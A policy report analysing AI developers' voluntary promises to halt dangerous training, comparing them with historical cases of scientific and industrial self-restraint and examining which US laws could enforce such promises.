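Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research and seem likely to speed progress up further. Anthropic decided that the second test would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that other factors might be slowing progress as fast as AI was speeding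 it up, so there would be no reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This is a defensible way to define the start of recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Small changes in wording may matter a lot here. The doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models in the autumn does not cross the threshold, because the estimate covered only well-specified tasks and used a different baseline. But it is close enough that the baseline, which Anthropic chooses, could determine whether the threshold is crossed.

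Anthropic promised more disclosure in exchange for the weaker promise to halt. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep itself to its mission, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. But the July version guarantees the completely unredacted report to only 200 employees, whereas the February version promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

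The early evidence on these promises is fairly encouraging. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and later a section of its February risk report. Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by developing an automated method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but it had published the goal and the date beforehand.

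Amodei repeated in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. This is the only unconditional promise to stop that remains, and it depends on the beliefs of the people who would have to close the company's main business.

### OpenAI's Charter and its framework

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that is about to build artificial general intelligence, and to help that rival instead. This is OpenAI's oldest and most drastic commitment to halt. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this description.

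The clause committing OpenAI to stop competing with a qualifying rival and assist it has stood for eight years, but it has never required OpenAI to give anything up, so its survival is weak evidence that the company would honor it. Invoking it now would mean telling investors that the company was going to help a competitor. OpenAI could best show that it still takes the clause seriously by explaining which rival would qualify and on what evidence.

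OpenAI made a more practical promise in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The company would rate each model's dangers as low, medium, high or critical. It would not release a model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, and it would not further develop one still rated above "high". This commitment to halt was unconditional and covered training as well as release.

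In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework and added an exception. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

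These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's appendix. Anthropic's duty can end because a rival is close, whereas OpenAI's exception applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using it. The exception also makes sense for misuse, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help with a cyberattack if anyone can already get that help from a rival's model. The same reasoning fails for loss of control, because one company's runaway system does not make another's less dangerous.

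The 2025 version still committed OpenAI to stopping further development at the "critical" level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The August 2026 pause over Astra is the closest any published halt clause has come to a real test. The result was encouraging but incomplete, because OpenAI stopped costly work before the rating was certain but decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

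### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, allowed alternatives to a halt. If a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or introduce further measures such as more precise warning tests. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

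Meta's framework of February 2025 has one of the plainest halt clauses. It commits Meta to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, if Meta cannot reduce that risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the clause does not cover a model that gives the same help as one already on the market, so it protects mainly against Meta being the first to provide such help.

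xAI promised the least. In its draft it reserved the option of temporarily shutting down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely, but wrote only that it "may" do so.

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each made part of their promises depend on what their rivals do. A conditional promise can be more useful than an unconditional one if it persuades others to reciprocate. But these companies wrote their conditions separately, with different triggers and no shared way to check whether the others had met them. If each company's duties weaken when a rival is careless, and none can prove to the others that it is careful, all of them may keep developing AI without breaking their promises.

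### Broken, rewritten or never tested

The promises fall into groups that call for different conclusions.

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | Four of the original 16 had published none by December 2025, and two had published something less | Broken by some |
| xAI: finish its draft framework within three months | Took about six | Broken |
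| Anthropic: test models every three months | Once three days late; the interval then became six months | Broken slightly, then rewritten |
| Anthropic: write the ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped a related commitment two months before activating ASL-3; ASL-4 remained largely undefined | Rewritten as it was about to apply |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Became conditional on rivals in February 2026 | Rewritten before it is known to have applied |
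| OpenAI: keep its safeguards whatever rivals do | Gained an exception in April 2025 | Rewritten; no announced use of the exception |
| OpenAI: stop developing a "critical" model | Paused some training in August 2026 on early evidence | Partly tested |
| OpenAI: stop competing with a careful leader | No rival declared to qualify | Never tested |
| Meta: stop developing a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | No model declared to qualify | Never tested |

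Every promise that a company clearly broke had a deadline. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but usually only the developer can tell that a model has crossed a danger threshold, so this pattern doesn't show that companies take deadlines less seriously than dangers. No public evidence shows that a company kept training a model after its own rules required it to stop. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, so its absence is only a weak reason for confidence.

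The better-documented problem is that companies rewrite their promises. A company learning about a new technology needs to be able to correct its rules, and several of Anthropic's changes were corrections. A rewrite deserves more suspicion the sooner the old rule would have constrained the company, and by that measure the dropped ASL-4 commitment looks worse than the change to the interval between tests. The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge this way, because nobody knows when the old promise would have required a pause.

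Developers could remove some of this doubt by promising to give notice before they weaken their rules. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can relax a rule and rely on the change the same day. If weaker rules took effect only six months after publication, a developer could still correct its mistakes, but it could not avoid a halt by rewriting its promise in the week the halt was required.

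## How voluntary restraint has worked in other sciences and industries

AI developers have been promising to halt for only about three years, and hardly any of their promises have been fully tested. Scientists, governments and manufacturers have made older promises of restraint whose outcomes are known. Biologists kept a research pause that had no legal force, while members of a chemical industry programme may have reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

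### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger.

In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a wider group of experiments with animal DNA, they asked only for care. They also asked the National Institutes of Health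 (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was easy to keep because it covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, and the 11 people who signed the letter calling for it included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique. A scientist who secretly carried out a forbidden experiment would also have gained little, because the reward came from publishing.

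Voluntary restraint can fail when one group refuses to take part. Time's *Doomsday* reports that in 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the others then saw little point in holding back.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with precautions that required stronger containment for riskier work. NIH turned these into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants, so scientists who broke the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost research funding after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

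The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. Congress considered bills to cover these companies but passed none, so they complied voluntarily. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

### The pause on transmissible bird flu

Influenza researchers also tried voluntary restraint in 2012. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that the viruses would be released by accident or that someone would copy the work to make a weapon.

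On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced that they would stop work of this kind for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments review the rules. Sixty days proved far too short, and the pause lasted until 23 January 2013.

The researchers ended their voluntary pause themselves. They wrote that scientists could resume work in countries that had decided on safety conditions, while those in the United States or with American funding should wait for the US government to set its own. The government published a framework for funding such research the next month. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving other dangerous microbes, it stopped new funding for a wider class of experiments that could make flu and some coronaviruses more dangerous. That halt lasted until December 2017. The researchers could not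 prolong or shorten it, unless they could find money elsewhere.

Both groups of biologists stopped before anyone had shown that their work would cause harm. But the flu researchers had already done the two experiments that caused the alarm, and both laboratories published their results during the pause.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without signing an agreement. Fallout from tests had caused worldwide alarm, and in the summer of 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret explosions. When they had finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

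Negotiations began on 31 October, but the Soviet Union carried on testing until 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that he would continue the suspension "for the time being". In the repeated game between two developers, each races forever once it detects a breach. Had Eisenhower followed that rule, he would have ended the moratorium in its first week.

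The promises to halt nuclear testing became looser over time. In December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promised only to announce it first, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. The halt lasted another 20 months on those terms.

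Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure that the other was complying. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a network of 170 control posts that the Geneva experts proposed but governments never built. It would have detected explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The underground estimate rested largely on a single test, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*. New American data suggested that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Burr and Montford write that this conclusion was wrong, but it made the Americans insist more strongly on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and the United States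 wanted at least seven.

The Soviet Union openly broke the moratorium on nuclear tests. France, which had never joined, carried out four tests between February 1960 and April 1961, and in May the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to resume its own. France did not test again that summer, but on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a weapon two days later. It had carried out three tests by 5 September, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. No government can organise three tests in a few days, so the Soviet Union must have prepared for them while the moratorium was in force. Its promises did not forbid such preparation. One of its negotiators later explained that the Soviet Union could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons.

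The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The 1963 treaty that followed covers less than the moratorium did. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* explains that both sides thought they could police a ban in those three environments with their existing equipment. They no longer had to agree on inspections, so after eight years of failed talks they settled the text within ten days. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* confirms that the treaty has no international verification and leaves each party to check compliance by its own technical means.

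The treaty also requires three months' notice before a party withdraws, compared with the two days' warning given in 1961. It provides for no fines or court, so the main deterrent is that the other parties could start testing again. None of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years, and the superpowers routinely tested underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

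### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry promised to improve its conduct, not to stop producing anything, but its Responsible Care programme provides the best statistical evidence on self-regulation without sanctions. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

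Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any particular amount. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

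King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care worked by comparing its members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. US law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory, which gave them data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

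A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill companies had to report as an emergency. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol, which made arsenic count 5,000 times as much. Large plants also emit more than small ones. For each branch of the industry in each year, they therefore estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

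expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, put on a common scale. A company improved if the average score of its plants, weighted by size, fell from one year to the next.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly.

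King and Lenox were cautious about that last result. In a second analysis, which removed fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method uses information only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had joined at the start. Members might also have reported their emissions more thoroughly in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier. The evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

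King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care worked as a smoke screen. If outsiders can't tell a careful member from a careless one, a company gets the benefit of belonging without doing the work. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices less after the industry set up the programme. Responsible Care thus seems to have protected the industry's reputation whether or not it reduced pollution.

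It may have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods found a reduction. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

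The programme's defenders responded to the criticism by changing the rules. They told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that there was also a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside body.

Third-party certification should have helped if the lack of independent checks was the main problem, but two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found no clear effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. The lack of a clear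 effect may be because certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, not whether it polluted less.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear power companies run to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

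### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009. The Commission said it would consider legislation if the industry fell short.

New cars sold in the EU still averaged about 154 grams in 2008. That figure covers all manufacturers, but it suggests that the industry achieved only about 70% of the promised reduction. Buyers wanted heavier, more powerful cars, which were profitable. The target applied to the association as a whole, so no company had individually broken a promise.

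The Commission had concluded by early 2007 that the industry would miss the target, and in 2009 the EU adopted a binding regulation. It set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that missed its target by five grams had to pay €235 for every car it sold.

The average fell below 130 grams in 2013 and to about 120 in 2015. Official emissions fell by nearly five grams a year after 2008, roughly twice as fast as under the voluntary promise. The law was probably not the only cause, because many countries also changed their car taxes and manufacturers became better at the laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015.

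### Which promises held

| Case | Parties | Cost of restraint | Visibility of a breach | Sanction or threat of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Laboratories worldwide | Months of delay to some experiments | High once someone published | None at first; later, loss of grants | Kept until funders' rules replaced it |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | 39 researchers at the start | A year's delay to one line of work | High once someone published | Funders could refuse money | Kept, then ended by the researchers |
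| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three states | Possible military disadvantage | High in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests | The others could resume | Held for 34 months, then openly broken |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | 130 to 160 companies in the study | Investment in cleaner plants | Low under the programme; higher through the public inventory | Expulsion, never used | No faster fall in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
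| European cars, 1998–2008 | Three trade associations | Less profit from large cars | High for the average | Possible legislation | Missed, then replaced by law |

Five cases are too few to separate these causes. Still, the carmakers broke their promise even though there were few of them and a breach was easy to see, and the threat of a law years later didn't outweigh the profit in larger cars. The biologists gave up little by pausing, and they depended on outside funders. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article on King's research, concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. The certification studies suggest that these checks may achieve little without the pressure.

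### How far the comparison with AI holds

An accident at one frontier developer can turn the public against all of them, as with chemical companies after Bhopal. The White House Accord is much like Responsible Care in that it requires internal controls but sets no threshold or penalty. Its signatories must hire outside auditors, as chemical companies had to from 2005. If those auditors mainly check that the controls exist, the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect safer models. Testing the models directly would be closer to measuring a chemical plant's emissions.

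The nuclear case is the closest match for a kill switch agreement, since it involved a few powerful rivals who each feared falling behind. Like the nuclear testing moratorium, the AI halts of 2026 allowed much related work to continue. A developer could spend a pause preparing its next training run, as the Soviet Union evidently prepared its tests, and be ready to start the day the pause ended. But in 1963 both sides could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, and a training run produces no comparable signal.

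The biologists' example does not fit frontier AI developers, because they are funded differently. NIH could enforce its guidelines because so many laboratories needed its grants, whereas frontier developers get their money from customers and investors. Cloud companies and large shareholders could in principle set conditions as NIH did. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are both cloud providers and large shareholders, also sell AI and earn more when developers use more computing power.

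The commercial stakes differ too. In 1974 there was no recombinant DNA industry to lose customers during a seven-month wait, and Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, was founded only in 1976. Biologists also gained little from secret experiments they could not publish, whereas an AI developer can profit from a secret model by using it to write software or improve the next model.

Outsiders could also tell that Responsible Care had not worked, because the law required factories to publish their emissions. King and Lenox had ten years of data on one of the most closely measured industries in the country, and warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many others. The European Commission likewise had annual figures for every carmaker, yet took almost nine years to decide that their promise had failed. If a government waited that long to judge AI developers' promises,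 the models those promises covered would be many generations out of date.

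## Whether existing law can hold a developer to a promise to halt

An AI developer that breaks a promise to halt may face legal consequences even though no law required the promise. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework in January, promising to stop training any model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a stated threshold. In June the developer's own tests show that a new model has reached the threshold, but the developer keeps training it. Several bodies of American and European law might apply, but most would make the developer pay for the breach without forcing it to stop training.

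### Contract

A contract requires each side to give or promise something in return for what it gets. A developer that publicly promises to halt asks the public for nothing in return, so members of the public have no contract to enforce.

A company's promise to the public can become a contract if it asks people to do something in return. The makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a supposed flu remedy, advertised £100 for anyone who used it as directed and still caught the flu. Louisa Carlill did, and in 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the company pay her. A halt commitment would be more like that advertisement if the developer offered a reward to anyone who proved that it had trained a model past its own threshold.

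American courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the promisor got nothing in return, provided that somebody reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A hospital that chose this developer's model because of the promise could try that argument. The court could limit the remedy to the hospital's losses from relying on the promise, perhaps the cost of changing suppliers.

A signed contract would give the hospital a stronger case. If the contract requires the developer to follow the January version of its framework for three years, and the developer trains past the threshold in that time, the hospital can sue without proving that anyone lied. If the contract doesn't specify the version, the developer may be able to amend the framework without breaching the contract. But damages compensate a customer for its own loss, and the hospital has probably lost nothing yet. It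 could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, arguing that money cannot make up for a catastrophe. Judges grant injunctions less readily than damages, and might hesitate to halt a huge project at the request of one customer.

A lender would have more leverage, because it could make training past the threshold a default and then demand early repayment. But Anthropic's existing contracts discourage a halt. The company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under deals it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A long halt would not release it from those bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that much of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that it warned investors that slow growth could increase the risk of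 default under its financing agreements.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation after the company signed a binding safety agreement with him. The reorganisation made OpenAI a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The agreement requires OpenAI to have an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

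Bonta could go to court if OpenAI abolished the committee or defied it. But the committee doesn't have to use its power, and the power concerns releases. If OpenAI were the developer in the example, it could keep training unless the committee found some other way to intervene.

### False statements and changed plans

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the section and doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

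The FTC would first have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Dario Amodei's claim that customers sometimes reward safety practices would help it, because a company can hardly say that safety wins business and also that nobody relies on what it says about safety. The rest of the case depends on what the developer said and when:

| What the developer did | Whether it deceived anyone |
|---|---|
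| Made the promise in January while planning to ignore it | Yes, but the proof would probably have to come from internal messages or witnesses |
| Meant the promise, crossed the threshold in June and left the promise on its website | Probably, from June onwards, because readers would think it still applied |
| Crossed the threshold in June and then announced that it had followed its framework | Yes, because the announcement was false |
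| Announced in May that it was dropping the promise, and crossed the threshold in June | Probably not |

The last row covers a changed plan, which is the hardest case for anyone trying to enforce a promise to halt. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which the company announced and explained, was such a change.

Changing a plan can still be unfair to people who acted on the old one. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised customers that it would not share their personal information. It later rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to old data was an unfair practice. A customer who signed a three-year contract because of a halt commitment could make a similar complaint. The comparison is imperfect because an AI customer can often leave, whereas Gateway's customers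 could not take back their data.

The FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop deceiving people, which the developer could obey by deleting the promise while continuing to train. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek large penalties once a company breaks an order. Facebook agreed to an FTC privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order. If an order required the developer to follow its safety framework, the next breach would be much more expensive.

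FTC orders can also cover models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required it to destroy the models it had developed with those photos. The FTC might seek a similar remedy against a developer that had trained a model past the threshold at which it promised to halt, but the link between the deception and the model would be weaker, because Everalbum had used the photos of the people it deceived.

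Section 5 also lets the FTC act against an unfair practice even if the developer made no promise. The agency must show that the practice is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Unfairness is the better basis for an order to stop dangerous training, but the FTC would have to prove the danger, and a broken promise would be only part of the evidence.

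ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which are formal demands for information. The subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators can use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

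When the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC seems unlikely to request a halt to a training run for now, because its chairman also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force and the president favours self-policing.

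### Investors

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave people who buy its shares new grounds to sue. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can recover losses if the documents for a share offering contained an important false statement or left out a fact that made them misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error, but the statement must have been wrong when the documents took effect. If the developer in the example honestly described its plans when it listed its shares in February, crossing the threshold in June would not make that description false.

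Later statements come under Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in buying and selling shares, including those of unlisted companies such as OpenAI. Investors who sue must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can also bring its own case.

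Investors also usually cannot sue a listed company over a statement about the future, such as "we will stop training at this threshold", if the company included a meaningful warning that it might not stop. This protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering or statements about the past, such as "we have followed our safety framework".

A company can mislead investors by warning that a problem may occur when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of possible security problems without revealing one it had already found. The developer could face the same argument if it warned in its July report that it "may" fail to follow its framework when it had already failed to do so in June.

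An investor who had read Anthropic's prospectus could hardly claim that the company had promised to halt alone. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic wrote that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* counts more than 90 pages of risk factors. Zvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

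Securities law also protects investors' money, but breaking a halt commitment might make them richer. Suppose investors buy 10 million of the developer's shares at $100 after a false statement, and the price falls to $80 when the truth comes out. They have lost up to $200 million and have a reason to sue. If the price instead rises to $120 because the new model is so good, they have no loss to recover, even though the breach and the danger are the same.

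### Directors, trustees and charities

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where members of the public cannot enforce this duty. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company or, when it is listed, at least $2 million in shares if that is less. At Anthropic's closing share price of $106.45 on the day it announced its training delay, about 18,800 shares would meet the $2 million threshold.

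The shareholders would then face a legal test that favors the directors. Delaware law protects directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in a decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The directors in the example could argue that stopping would have let less careful rivals set the pace, as Anthropic argued when it rewrote its policy.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the company's Class T directors, who are to form a majority of the board and could order a halt. But Zvi found that a single share entrusted to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He regards the Trust as a good governance body but not a safety body. The Trust could help a board that wants to keep a promise to halt, but it gives outsiders no right to enforce that promise in court.

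OpenAI's structure gives public officials a larger role. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they can go to court if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission. Delaware's attorney general also secured a term requiring the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The directors therefore can't use profit to justify training past a threshold. They could still say that the mission required them to keep up with less careful rivals, and a judge might be reluctant to overrule them.

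### State laws on safety frameworks

Three states have taken up the more direct approach of requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. It also must not make "a materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with" that framework, unless it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

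The developer in the example breaks the first duty in June, when it keeps training. If it then claims to have followed its framework, it also breaks the second. Because the statute makes this developer's voluntary promise a legal duty, the attorney general doesn't need to find a deceived customer or a shareholder who lost money.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. A court might count each day of forbidden training as a separate violation, but the penalties would still be at most about 1% of the company's revenue for those days.

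The statute does not mention injunctions, but California's Unfair Competition Law might allow one. That law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the attorney general can treat a breach of another statute as a breach of it. Courts can then order the company to stop. This argument is untested, but if it succeeded, a judge could order the developer to follow its framework, which in the example means halting the training run.

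The developer might escape its promise to halt by changing the framework. SB 53 lets it do so at any time if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. On a plain reading, the developer could drop the threshold, train past it the next day and tell the public a month later. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the statute did not require it to keep the old text.

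SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages the risks of internal use, but the framework doesn't have to include a promise to halt. Vague promises are also hard to enforce. A meeting at which executives considered a pause and decided against it might satisfy Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" one. Stricter enforcement could therefore lead developers to promise less. Still, a developer can't avoid a law like SB 53 by publishing nothing, as it could if only deception law applied.

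New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it is close to California's law, including the duty to follow a published framework, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they had promised, but the amendments removed that rule. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

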